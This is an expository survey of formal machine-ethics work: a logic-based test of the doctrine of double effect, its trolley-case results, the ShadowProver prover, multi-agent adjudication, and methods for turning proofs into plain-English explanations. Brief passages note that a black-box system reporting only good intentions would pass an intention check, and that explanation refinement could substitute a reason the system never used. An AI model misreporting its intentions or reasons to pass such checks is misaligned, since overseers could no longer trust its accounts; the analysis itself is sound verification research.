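The 2017 formalisation tests whether agent a may perform action α at time t in situation σ. The background description Γ includes the agent's beliefs and intentions. The designer also supplies a utility function μ that assigns a value to each fluent at each time, a threshold γ that the net benefit must exceed, and a horizon H beyond which effects do not count.

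| Clause | Requirement | Formal test |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | α is not forbidden | Γ does not prove O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)) |
| F2 | the net benefit is large enough | the sum below exceeds γ |
| F3a | a intends a good effect | Γ proves that a intends at least one good effect |
| F3b | a intends no bad effect | for each bad effect, Γ does not prove that a intends it |
| F4 | the harm is not a means to the good | Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one |
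| F5 | a would rather not have to do α | none |

The sum in F2 runs over every moment y from t + 1 to H:

- Σ (total μ(f, y) of the fluents that α starts − total μ(f, y) of the fluents that α stops)

The test for F1 in the table follows the paper's description in words. The paper's printed formula has an extra ¬ in front of O, which would reverse the test.

F1 and F3b are satisfied when a proof is missing, so gaps in the description count in favour of the action. If the designer forgets a prohibition, the action it would have forbidden passes F1. Likewise, an agent passes F3b if nobody has recorded its bad intentions.

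F4 needs a definition of "means", which the event calculus does not have. Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's definition, one effect is a means to another if the second no longer occurs after the program deletes every formula that mentions the things involved in the first. For example, if someone throws a stone at a window and the window breaks, deleting the formulas that mention the stone leaves the window intact, so the throw was a means to the breakage.

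The definition is crude, as they acknowledge. If someone hits a window with a bat, the hit involves the window as well as the bat, so the program deletes the window too. The test then finds that the window doesn't break, because there is no window. Its answer is right in this case, but it would have been the same whether or not the hit mattered.

F5 expresses the idea that the doctrine is for situations an agent would rather not be in. It requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. This reasoning is computationally hard, and the paper leaves it to future work. The definition of compliance also lies outside the language of the calculus, so a program can establish that an action complies, but no formula can express that the agent knows this.

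### Two trolley cases

The paper tests the formalisation on two well-known dilemmas. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent intervenes. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it, which will kill that person. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold γ is 0.5.

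The designer gives the agent a duty to save the two people, and the schema that turns duties into intentions produces an intention to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the agent to derive this duty from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects whom to save.

To compare one death with two, the program has to simulate each case with and without the action. F2 as written counts only what the action starts or stops. It leaves out a death that the action prevents, because that death never begins.

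| | Switching the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | permissible | not permissible |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took another 0.57 seconds across both cases, which brings the total to a little over four seconds for two very small worlds.

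Only F4 distinguishes the cases. If the program deletes the person on the side track, the switch still saves the other two, so this person's death is a side effect. If it deletes the person whom the agent would push, nothing stops the trolley, so this person's death is the means of saving the two.

The doctrine should give these verdicts, but the intention operator does not account for the difference between them. Someone who pushes a person in front of a trolley to stop it presumably intends the collision. The program cannot prove this, because no schema derives an intention to use a means from an intention to achieve an end. F3b is therefore satisfied in both cases, and the test about causes is what distinguishes them.

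This also affects the paper's claim to cover the doctrine of triple effect, which the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed in 2007. The doctrine allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. If a designer implemented this by dropping F4, the program would also approve the push.

### Building an agent and checking one

A designer can use the formalisation to build an agent that acts only after proving that its action complies. The designer can also add it as a layer on top of an existing system, which the layer checks much as a verification program checks software. The existing system can be a planner, a neural network or anything else, as long as the layer has access at every moment to what the system intends and what the system is forbidden to do.

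Such a check must consider an agent's intentions as well as its behaviour. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars have the same utilities and options, but only the one without this intention complies with the doctrine.

Some critics reply that a program could work out intentions from utilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord answer that winning a million dollars has high utility, but most rational people do not intend to win it, because they know they almost certainly won't. Utility and the perceived chance of success both contribute to an intention, but how they do so is an open research question.

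How easily a system can meet the requirement depends on its design. A classical planner has an explicit goal, which serves as its intention. A system that only maximises a reward has no other goal, so its designer would have to specify which states it is trying to reach. The paper only sketches these two applications. A complete black box is impossible to verify. Asking it what it intends would mean relying on its honesty, and a system that reported only its good intention would satisfy both F3a and F3b.

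The problem is even harder when a machine has to judge a human. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes AI that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. The proposal starts from the idea that killing an innocent person is wrong because it prevents the victim from reaching any future goal. In one simulation, the prover proves in less than a second that an attacker's gun must lock. In the other, it proves in three seconds that a gun must stay unlocked so that its user can kill the attacker and save four police officers.

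The paper requires the guarding AI to be able to learn the human's intentions. Its simulations show that the verdict follows once someone has written those intentions as formulas, but not how a gun could detect the intentions of the person holding it.

The police case also shows that the removal test can be strange. The police save themselves by killing the attacker, which looks like using a harm as a means. But if the program deletes the attacker, the threat disappears too and the officers survive, so the 2017 definition classifies the killing as a side effect. Most people would accept the verdict, but perhaps for a different reason.

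### How ShadowProver searches for proofs

All these checks need a program that can find proofs in the calculus. It makes sense to reuse a program for first-order logic, which has statements about individuals and about "all" and "some", because such programs are well developed. The fastest method would treat knowledge and belief as ordinary predicates, but this brings back the contradiction about Moe. Another method encodes every rule of the calculus in first-order logic, which is accurate but can be extremely slow.

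The laboratory's prover alternates between first-order proof and the modal rules. The RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* page describes a loop:

1. Replace each modal formula with a single letter, its "shadow".
2. Run a first-order prover on the result.
3. If it finds no proof, apply the modal rules to derive new premises, and start again.

For example, suppose the robot knows that the smoke alarm sounded, there is a rule that the carer comes if the alarm sounded, and the goal is to prove that the carer comes. In the first round, the program replaces "the robot knows that the alarm sounded" with the letter s, from which the first-order prover can derive nothing useful. The program then applies the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, which adds "the alarm sounded" as a premise, and the prover reaches the goal in the second round.

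Shadowing also blocks the bad inference about Moe, because it replaces "the detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" with one letter and "the detective knows that Moe is the killer" with another. Neither letter contains a name, so "Moe" cannot replace "the owner of the knife".

In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) explain why they did not use an existing modal prover. Ethical principles combine several attitudes in one rule. They also depend on what the agent intended at the time of the action, so each operator needs a time. Comparing actions by their consequences requires quantifiers.

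Some principles also require beliefs about oneself. An extended version of double effect allows self-sacrifice by permitting an agent to use harm as a means if it knows that only it will suffer. A robot that believes that only "unit 7" will suffer may not meet this condition, because it may not realise that it is unit 7.

The prover should also handle simple arithmetic and causation, produce explanations of its reasoning that people can check, and search for the most ethical action as well as test a given one. The small calculus in the 2019 paper covers several attitudes, times and quantifiers, but not beliefs about oneself. Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that the algorithm finds only correct proofs, or that it finds every correct proof. They also had no benchmark results, because no similar prover for the calculus existed.

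Provers for more conventional modal logics do have such results. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems* (2022) compares provers built for modal logic with a method that translates modal problems into classical logic. The two approaches were about equally good at proving theorems, but the translation was better at showing that a conjecture does not follow.

F1 and F3b require showing that something does not follow. In first-order logic, no program can do this in every case, because a search for a proof that does not exist may never end. If the designer sets a time limit and treats a timeout as the absence of a proof, the robot could approve a forbidden action because the proof of the prohibition took too long to find. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that they will run into efficiency problems, and they suggest building a library of common proof patterns. They are cautiously optimistic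 because people who verify software routinely overcome the same difficulty.

### When agents disagree

A robot often depends on reports from other machines, and these can conflict. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, describe an "adjudicator" that decides what to believe in such cases. It uses a simpler calculus with operators only for belief and common knowledge, and grades each belief from 1 to 4:

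- Level 1: at least one other agent believes it.
- Level 2: believing it is more reasonable than suspending judgement.
- Level 3: believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite.
- Level 4: every agent believes it.

In their example, a military squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that terrorists may be using. The adjudicator applies double effect, and everything depends on F2, the clause about net benefit. Four reports arrive in turn:

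| Report | Level of the belief that F2 fails |
|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports a person both inside and not inside | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 |
| The repaired drone sees that they are civilians with a car engine | 3 |

The adjudicator treats the contradictory report as a suspension of judgement. It ends with a level 3 belief that F2 fails, so it does not approve the attack. The prover took 2.9 to 3.8 seconds per report.

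The decision is sensible, but the reasoning behind it is less convincing. At the end, two machines support the belief that F2 fails and one opposes it. One of the two is the high-altitude drone, which reported an empty building, though the radar and the repaired drone have since found people inside. The adjudicator still counts the high-altitude drone's report because it checks only whether each machine's conclusion implies that F2 fails.

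The formal definition of "more reasonable" does not match the verbal one, which says that a belief is more reasonable if more agents hold it. The formula requires only that for every agent on the other side there is some agent on this side, and it can be the same agent each time. Read literally, the formula would keep the belief at level 3 throughout, and would put the opposite belief at level 3 too once the radar had reported.

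Bringsjord and colleagues discuss a more general objection based on Arrow's impossibility theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that no method can combine a group's preferences into a single ranking and satisfy a few reasonable conditions unless one member is a dictator. They reply that their agents submit claims with supporting arguments, which carry more information than preferences, and that the adjudicator is a kind of "benevolent dictator" that decides by the strength of those arguments. This answers the objection, but the hospital example makes little use of the reply because its levels depend on who believes what, not on how good their arguments are.

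Other critics object that perception is the hard part, and that someone must write the adjudicator's knowledge by hand. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their method starts only after sensor data has been turned into a formula, and they leave perception to other researchers. They plan to supply knowledge by connecting the system to existing databases of facts. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* extends the work with a dedicated program called ShadowAdjudicator and case studies that include a physical robot.

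### Meaning without possible worlds

Standard deontic logic explains "ought" by what is true in ideal worlds. The RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* page describes a different approach, in which a logician starts with an ordinary logical system, adds operators for mental verbs such as "believes", removes the part that defines when formulas are true, and adds inference schemata for the new operators. The meaning of "believes" then comes entirely from the rules for using it in proofs.

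The laboratory justifies this by appeal to human thought. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019), in *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, argue that possible worlds are not cognitively realistic, and that it is hard to use them to model the argument or justification that knowledge requires. This is a fair point about explanation, because if the robot knows that the user fell, we may want to see its grounds, and a set of worlds in which the user fell does not contain any.

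The approach also removes a safeguard. Logicians usually check a system by proving that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Bringsjord and colleagues write in their paper on adjudication that this check makes no sense for a cognitive calculus, because only the rules determine what is true. A designer who adds a bad rule therefore changes the meaning of an operator, and no theorem will reveal the mistake. A failed proof also gives the designer no counter-model, such as the one in which Yara returns the hammer on time without walking.

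The 2019 work offers a partial remedy for a small fragment whose only operator is belief. Each model is a set of formulas plus a smaller model of each agent's beliefs. A plain statement is true if it can be proved from the set, and "the robot believes that p" is true if p is true in the robot's model. The fragment has no times, intentions or duties, so it cannot express double effect.

If the rules give the operators their meaning, anyone who reuses the operators also needs the rules. *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (Vacura, 2020) adapts the calculus into a vocabulary for describing agents such as self-driving cars, but makes the inference rules optional to keep the vocabulary lightweight. A car that uses the vocabulary without the rules can record that another driver intends to turn, but "intends" is then only a label, without the calculus's rules for what follows from it.

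### The project in 2026

In August 2026, the RAIR Lab's website listed the calculus and ShadowProver as current projects and the work on moral reasoning, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, as a past one. The page about the calculus offered a parser for controlled English, but still described a parser for ordinary English as "coming soon" and a set of example formulas with English equivalents as in development.

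An outside engineer can download and run ShadowProver, but according to the RAIR Lab's installation instructions as of June 2024, it requires Java 8, which was released in 2014, and is known to fail on newer versions.

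## Turning a formal proof into plain English

When a care robot acts on a proof, showing someone the proof may not be enough to explain why the robot called emergency support. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) rejects the idea that a system is explainable just because it reasons with symbols. Early expert systems could list the rules that had led to a decision, but these lists gave users too little information about the system's goals and strategy.

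A short example shows the difficulty. Suppose the smoke rule requires the robot to call and to tell the user about the call. The alarm sounds at night, the robot calls, and the user's daughter asks why. Let m stand for "the smoke alarm sounded", n for "it was night", c for "the robot calls" and t for "the robot tells the user". In standard deontic logic, the robot's proof could be:

1. m ∧ n (premise)
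2. m → O(c ∧ t) (premise)
3. m (from line 1)
4. O(c ∧ t) (from lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. (c ∧ t) → c (tautology)
6. O((c ∧ t) → c) (from line 5, by necessitation)
7. O((c ∧ t) → c) → (O(c ∧ t) → Oc) (axiom)
8. O(c ∧ t) → Oc (from lines 6 and 7, by modus ponens)
9. Oc (from lines 4 and 8, by modus ponens)

The daughter needs to know only that the alarm sounded and that the robot has to call when it does, both of which are in lines 1 and 2. Lines 5 to 8 only derive "call" from "call and tell the user", a step she would take without noticing. In *Reconstructing proofs at the assertion level*, Huang likewise complains that formal proofs in general have too many steps, even though each one is easy to understand.

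The notation also hides an important difference between lines 2 and 5. Both are conditionals, but line 2 is a rule that somebody wrote for this household, whereas line 5 would be true in any household. A word-for-word translation doesn't help, because it turns line 6 into "it ought to be that if the robot calls and tells the user, it calls", which could be mistaken for a house rule.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that people who write proofs in ordinary language leave out some steps to keep the text readable. A program that explains proofs has to do the same, so it needs a way to decide which steps the reader doesn't need.

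### A template for every rule

Felty and Hager (1988), in *Explaining Modal Logic Proofs*, wrote a text template for each rule of inference. Their program stores a proof as a tree, with the conclusion at the root. To explain a step, it first generates the text for the steps above it, then joins these texts using the template for the rule. For a proof by cases, the program states that there are two cases, inserts the explanation of each, and adds that the conclusion holds in either case.

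Their main example is a puzzle about knowledge. A queen paints a white dot on each of her two advisors' foreheads and tells them that at least one of them has a dot. Each can see only the other's forehead. The first advisor says she does not know whether she has a dot. The second can then conclude that she has one, because otherwise the first would have seen a bare forehead and known that the dot was her own.

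The program can explain this proof in two ways. The short version leaves out the step from "the first advisor knows that p" to p, on the assumption that the reader understands that whatever is known is true. The longer version, for readers who want to see the possible worlds behind the proof, shows which formulas hold in which "situation". Both versions leave the formulas in symbols, although Felty and Hager say that putting them into words would be fairly easy.

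Changing the proof also improved the explanation. "At least one advisor has a dot" is naturally written as the disjunction p₁ ∨ p₂, but the proof uses ¬p₂ → p₁ so that the text follows the second advisor's reasoning.

The same method would shorten the robot's proof. If the designer treated lines 5 to 8 as a single rule and gave it an empty template, the output could be "The alarm sounded. The robot therefore ought to call and tell the user." But an empty template hides a rule wherever it occurs, whether or not the step matters to the reader. The step from "call and tell the user" to "call" is trivial here, but it would matter if the daughter asked whether the robot could have called without telling anyone. The advantage of using templates is that every sentence they produce corresponds to something in the proof.

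### Steps that a mathematician would recognise

Mathematicians usually justify a step by citing a definition or a theorem rather than a rule of logic. In *PROVERB*, Huang (1994) used this observation to regroup the steps of a proof before putting it into words.

Suppose every element of a set U is also in a set F, so that U is a subset of F, and b is in U. A textbook would say that b is in F "by the definition of subset". A formal proof has to write out the definition, apply it to U and F, apply the result to b, and use modus ponens. Proofs found by machine often contain detours as well. PROVERB replaces all of this with one step. It works through the proof from the conclusion backwards and does the following at each line:

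1. It collects the definitions and theorems on which the line depends.
2. It looks for earlier lines from which a single one of these definitions or theorems would yield the line directly.
3. If it finds them, it deletes everything in between and cites the definition or theorem as the reason.

In Huang's example, a proof about groups shrinks from 134 lines to 15. Eleven of these cite a definition or theorem, and the other four introduce or discharge temporary assumptions, which a textbook would also mention. Proofs that were already tidy shrink less, keeping about a third of their steps. The method does poorly on indirect proofs, where most lines serve only to derive a contradiction and definitions justify few of them.

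PROVERB then plans the text. If the proof has a familiar shape, such as a proof by cases, PROVERB presents it using a standard scheme. Otherwise, where possible, it continues with a step about the objects it has just mentioned, as a human writer would.

Norms could be used the way definitions are used in mathematics. The robot's nine lines would become one step: the alarm sounded, so by the smoke rule the robot ought to call. PROVERB could not do this as it stands, because it forms its larger steps by taking apart ordinary logical formulas and has no rule for taking apart a formula inside O. If a designer added such a rule, the program could give roughly the answer the daughter wanted and name the norm that applied.

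### Which wording readers understand

A formula can have many correct translations, and some are much easier to misread than others. Mayn and van Deemter (2020), in *Towards Generating Effective Explanations of Logical Formulas*, illustrate this with a formula about two blocks:

- ¬Cube(x) ∧ ¬(Smaller(x, y) ∨ SameShape(x, y))

In a literal translation, the second half says "it is not the case that x is smaller than y", followed by "or" and the claim that the two shapes are the same. Readers can't tell whether "it is not the case that" also covers the claim about shape, and a parser finds three readings of the whole sentence. A better version uses "nor". The most natural version would say that x is at least as large as y and has a different shape, but to produce it, a program must know that "not smaller" means "at least as large", and the formula doesn't contain that information.

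Mayn and van Deemter generated eight equivalent formulas, put each into words and ran a parser on the results. Some sentences had one reading and others as many as 11. Counting readings is a useful way to filter out ambiguous sentences, but the parser may find readings that would never occur to a person, and people may misread a sentence that is grammatically unambiguous. Readers also tend to take "if" as "if and only if". Someone who reads "if the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls" may conclude that it never calls otherwise, and be surprised when it calls about a fall.

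They proposed reader studies to settle such questions but did not report any. Later work has tested some of the choices. The Utrecht thesis *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* presents LoLa, a system that simplifies a formula before translating it. Human judges found its translations effective. Simplifying usually means shortening, and Calò, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Is Shortest Always Best?*, examine whether the shortest formula is the best starting point.

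Evidence about how readers respond to whole proofs is still limited after almost four decades of work. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, July 2026) reports that participants in the team's earlier studies preferred short proofs to long ones, and proofs drawn as trees to those written as text. These preferences were stronger among people good at logical reasoning, so a tree may not suit the daughter.

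One experiment tested whether people who already know a subject need less of the proof. Each of 95 participants studied two proofs about invented worlds, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one proof, they watched a video explaining the background to about half of its steps. Each proof started collapsed, and participants clicked to reveal its steps. The video made no significant difference to the number of clicks, the time taken or the perceived difficulty.

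Prior knowledge may still matter. Borgwardt and colleagues repeated the task with seven people who knew some logic and interviewed them. Some said they had opened the whole proof because they doubted what they remembered from the video. Participants could also pass the comprehension test without reading the proof, and the instructions to understand the proof but click only when necessary were partly contradictory.

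### A small language model learns to summarise proofs

In *Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal-Logic Proofs*, Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2023) replaced templates with a language model. They argued that every logic needs its own templates and that templates cannot summarize only the main points of a proof. As far as they knew, nobody had used a language model to explain proofs in any logic before.

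They worked with a very small relative of the deontic cognitive event calculus. It has operators for perception (P), belief (B) and desire (D), but none for obligation, and four rules of inference:

- An agent believes what it perceives.
- An agent that believes φ ∧ ψ believes φ.
- An agent that believes φ believes φ ∨ ψ.
- An agent that believes φ → ψ and φ believes ψ.

All the proofs are about the weather. The researchers made 30 pairs of proofs and English explanations by hand. They used 20 to fine-tune PEGASUS, a language model designed to summarize a text by rephrasing it instead of copying its sentences, and kept ten for testing.

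In one test case, an agent reasons about what to carry. Let r stand for "it is raining", w for "it is windy", u for "umbrella" and j for "rain jacket". Leaving out the agent and the time, the input is:

1. B(r) (given)
2. B(¬w) (given)
3. B(r ∧ ¬w) (from lines 1 and 2, by conjunction introduction in belief)
4. B((r ∧ ¬w) → D(u ∨ j)) (given)
5. D(u ∨ j) (from lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens in belief)

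The human-written text begins "The agent desires an umbrella or a rainjacket". It explains that the agent believes it should have this desire if it is raining and not windy, and believes that it is raining and not windy. The machine-written text gives the same reasons in almost the same words, but begins "The agent desires umbrellas and rain jackets". Changing "or" to "and" makes the conclusion false. If a robot had a duty to call emergency support or the carer, the same error would make it seem that a robot that called only one had left half its duty undone.

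The input proof also has two faulty steps. None of the four printed rules allows line 3, because the rule for conjunctions only splits them. The rule used for line 5 would show only that the agent believes it has the desire, not that the agent actually has it. A program that checked proofs against the printed rules would therefore reject this one. This matters little for a test of summarising, but it shows why an explainer should take its proofs from a prover.

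Two other outputs had different errors, although Giancola and colleagues judged the first excellent. In the first, the agent believes that the road is slippery because it believes that it is raining and that rain or snow makes roads slippery. The machine's explanation is only that the agent believes "it is raining or snowing on the road". It omits the rule, and a reader can't tell which of the two the agent believed. In the second, the agent should infer a rainbow from earlier rain and present sunshine. The machine's explanation omits the rainbow and says that the agent believes it is sunny and raining because it believes it is sunny and raining.

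Giancola and colleagues graded the outputs by hand, because automatic similarity measures barely distinguish "because it is raining" from "because it is not raining". They report that six of the ten summaries matched the proof, two did not match but were logically correct, and three neither matched nor were logically correct. These figures add up to 11. If six is right, four summaries did not match, but we cannot tell how many of those four were also logically incorrect. All ten were grammatical, which makes the errors harder to notice.

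The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because later models can summarise much longer proofs without special training. But there is still no guarantee that a language model's English matches the proof, even though it reads better than a template's. Giancola and colleagues identified this problem and suggested either adding a rule-based component to enforce the match or replacing the language model with a system that generates text from explicit knowledge.

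A compromise is to base the explanation's structure on the proof and use a language model to write the sentences. In *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025), a language model first describes each step separately. It then summarises the steps that lead to each intermediate goal, and combines these summaries until it reaches the main conclusion. This is close to Felty and Hager's procedure, but uses a language model instead of templates.

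### Steps too close to the conclusion

*ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models on a harder benchmark of 150 verified proofs about cells, recipes and drones. Nine language models had to choose up to three key steps from each proof, summarise the proof, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot.

In one case, the proof concludes that a drone has warning level 5. A human annotator wrote, "Warning! Propeller p1 has detached and drone d is unbalanced!" A small model wrote that the drone had a damage warning, which had triggered warning level 5. The model's message is correct, but a pilot cannot act on it.

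Jobanputra and colleagues found this pattern throughout. They measured how far each chosen step was from the conclusion, on a scale from 0 (the conclusion itself) to 1 (the deepest premises). The steps people chose averaged about 0.4, and at least 0.5 for drones, while most models chose steps close to the conclusion. In the care robot's case, such a model's explanation to the daughter would be that the robot called because it had a duty to call.

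Five people also rated the outputs of four of the models. For faithfulness to the proof, the human-written messages averaged 4.96 and the best model 4.44; for suitability to the reader, the averages were 4.59 and 3.89. The weakest of the four models often wrote that two classes were "equivalent" when the proof showed only that one was part of the other. PEGASUS made the same kind of error with "and" and "or".

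The evidence that poorly chosen steps cause poor messages is weaker. One expert rated messages for 20 drone cases in which the models had chosen steps near the conclusion. Three of the four models scored below their overall average, but the fourth scored above it. The models were mostly small, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

### Sending the explanation back to a prover

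Since a fluent explanation can be wrong, some researchers translate it back into logic and test whether it is valid. An explanation is valid if the conclusion follows from it together with what we already know. For example, "a woman is playing the violin" does not by itself imply "a woman is playing an instrument", but it does if we add the explanation "a violin is an instrument".

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, built a system called Explanation-Refiner that repeats this test until the explanation passes:

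1. A language model translates the explanation into axioms, and the known facts and the conclusion into a theorem.
2. Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, looks for errors in the grammar of the formulas, and the language model corrects them.
3. The language model drafts a proof, and Isabelle checks each step.
4. If a step fails, the language model receives the failed step and the error message, rewrites the explanation and starts again, up to ten times.

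*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called Faithful-Refiner, which analyses the grammar of each sentence before translating it. It also tries to derive a contradiction from the axioms, because an explanation with inconsistent axioms would be accepted as proof of any conclusion.

Each system was tested on 100 examples from each of three collections. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed at the start and at the end:

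| System and language model | e-SNLI (one sentence each) | QASC (usually two) | WorldTree (up to 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |

Faithful-Refiner's final result on WorldTree fell from 56% to 17% when GPT-4o received feedback only on whether the proof had succeeded, not on which step had failed.

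Many of the original explanations failed because the language model had written faulty formulas. The low starting figures therefore do not mean that most of the explanations were bad, and part of the improvement comes from better translation. In the 2024 study, the older model Llama 2 ended with 7% on e-SNLI. The figure was 65% when GPT-4 did the translation and Llama 2 did everything else.

A pass does not guarantee a good explanation either. An explanation can be valid but false, as when the 2024 system wrote "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is wrong about snakes. Human checkers found few such errors. An explanation can also pass by repeating the conclusion, which happened occasionally with the longer examples.

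The prover also cannot check whether a formula means the same as the sentence it represents. Faithful-Refiner uses a language model to check how the formulas express words such as "all" and "some". When the researchers removed this check from the version with DeepSeek-V3, slightly more explanations passed on e-SNLI and QASC, but human checkers found more errors of this kind.

By 2026, part of the same group was using the method both to check explanations and to help agents make decisions. In *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), Quan, Xiong and colleagues had language models play a game in which five players receive the same secret word and a spy receives a different one. The players describe their words and vote on who the spy is. One type of agent used Isabelle to test whether the others' descriptions fitted its own word. As spies, these agents won 17% of their games on average, about a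 quarter more often than agents that reasoned about the others' roles without a prover. The language model that cast each vote had access to the prover's results but could ignore them.

### A valid explanation that is not the real one

An explanation of an agent's decision is faithful if it reports the reasoning the agent actually used. Other work in this literature uses the word differently. In ProofTeller, a text is faithful if the proof supports its claims. In the 2025 paper by Quan and colleagues, a formula is faithful if it matches the English sentence it was translated from, which the system measures by turning the formula back into English and comparing the result with the original sentence. Neither test covers how an agent made a decision.

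Suppose the user is on the floor and has not refused help when the smoke alarm sounds. The robot calls, and its proof uses the smoke rule. A language model that is given the rules and the events, but not the proof, generates the explanation "I called because you were on the floor." A prover will accept this, since the floor rule also required a call. But the user may conclude that saying "I'm fine" would have prevented the call, and be annoyed when they say this next time and the robot calls about smoke anyway.

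Repairing an explanation can make this worse. Explanation-Refiner changes the text until the conclusion follows and drops any sentence the proof does not need. If the robot called for a bad reason, an accurate account of that reason would fail the test. The language model would then have to rewrite it, and could substitute a good reason that played no part in the decision.

Verbalisation is safer in this respect because it starts from a proof. If the robot stored the proof before it acted, a designer could translate each reason in the English text back into a formula, then check that the formula appears in the proof and that the conclusion follows. "You were on the floor" would fail this check because it does not appear in the stored proof. The translation could still be wrong, and the check would be useless if the robot did not act on the proof.

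## Explanations built from arguments, unobserved events and causes

A stored proof records how the care robot derived a duty, but people often have other questions after something goes wrong. The user's daughter may ask why one of two conflicting rules took priority, how the user got a bruise when nobody saw a fall, or whether the robot caused an ambulance to arrive late. Researchers have used formal argumentation to explain conflicts between duties, abduction to infer unobserved events, and logical tests of causation to trace harm back to an agent's choices.

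### Arguments for and against a duty

In formal argumentation, an argument is a chain of rules that leads from facts to a conclusion. A program can settle a conflict between arguments as follows:

1. It builds every argument that the facts and norms support.
2. It finds the arguments that attack each other because their conclusions conflict.
3. It uses priorities to decide which attacks succeed. An attack fails if the attacking argument is weaker than its target.
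4. It accepts a set of arguments that do not defeat one another and that together defeat anything that defeats a member.

Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, give an example about credit activities, such as lending. Slightly simplified, the rules are:

- s₁: Nobody may lend.
- s₂: Anyone with a credit licence may lend.
- s₃: Anyone acting for an employer with a credit licence may lend.
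- s₄: Anyone under a ban may not lend.
- s₅: Insolvency leads to a ban.

Rules s₂ and s₃ outrank s₁, and s₄ outranks s₂ and s₃. Suppose a lender has a licence but is insolvent. The licence supports an argument for lending, by s₂, while the insolvency supports an argument against it, by s₅ and then s₄. Since s₄ outranks s₂, the argument against lending wins, and no other rule can defeat it.

Di Florio and colleagues define a normative explanation as a minimal set of arguments that justifies the conclusion. Here the explanation is that the lender is insolvent and therefore under a ban. The explanation omits the licence because the licence does not support the conclusion.

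An explanation is stable if it still holds whatever further facts come to light. The explanation from insolvency is stable because no rule outranks s₄. If we know only that the lender has a licence, we can explain why lending is allowed, but this explanation is unstable. Evidence of insolvency would overturn it, and in court the other side will be looking for such evidence.

The same distinction would help the care robot's user. Under the priorities given earlier, smoke overrides a refusal and a refusal overrides the floor rule. "I called because of the smoke" is therefore a stable explanation, but "I called because you were on the floor" is unstable because a refusal would have changed the decision. A designer could make the robot add, "I would not have called if you had refused."

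Di Florio and colleagues show that checking whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete, so it can be slow. A single set of extra facts can prove an explanation unstable, but to prove it stable, a program may have to rule out every such set. With 20 possible facts, there are more than a million sets.

Their translation into deontic logic is less convincing because it treats every accepted conclusion as an obligation. As a result, s₂ would oblige every licence holder to lend, although the law only permits them to.

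### What a normative explanation leaves out

Yu and Lu (2024), in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, keep obligation and permission separate. They designed their system for makers of self-driving cars, who have to justify design decisions to regulators. Each norm rests on a legal or ethical principle, and the priorities rank these principles. Their explanation for a conclusion contains:

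- the norms in an accepted argument for the conclusion, and the principle behind its last norm
- the norms in an accepted argument that defends the first one, and the principle behind its last norm
- the priorities between these principles

An argument can also defend itself, in which case the first two items are the same.

In the main example, a car carrying a passenger encounters a dog in the road. Braking hard would endanger the passenger. The car could instead swerve into a tree, which would damage the car, or into a street lamp, which would damage public property. Passenger safety outranks the protection of animals, so the car ought not to brake hard, and it ought to swerve to avoid hurting the dog. There is no principle for choosing between the tree and the lamp, so the car follows the manufacturer's preference and hits the tree.

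The formal explanation for hitting the tree includes the norms about the passenger, the dog and swerving, and the priority of human safety over animal life. It omits the manufacturer's preference, so it cannot explain why the car hit the tree rather than the lamp. Yu and Lu defend this omission by arguing that the manufacturer has some discretion, but a regulator may well want to know how the manufacturer used it.

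An explanation that fits the definition can also omit the overridden norm. In another example, a future law gives the only passenger in a self-driving car the duties of a driver, including the duty to stay sober. This duty overrides a rule that passengers need not be sober. The explanation includes the norms about drivers but neither the passenger rule nor its lower rank, because it draws only on accepted arguments. Yet Yu and Lu want legal explanations to include reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A designer could meet this requirement by adding each defeated argument and the priority that defeated it.

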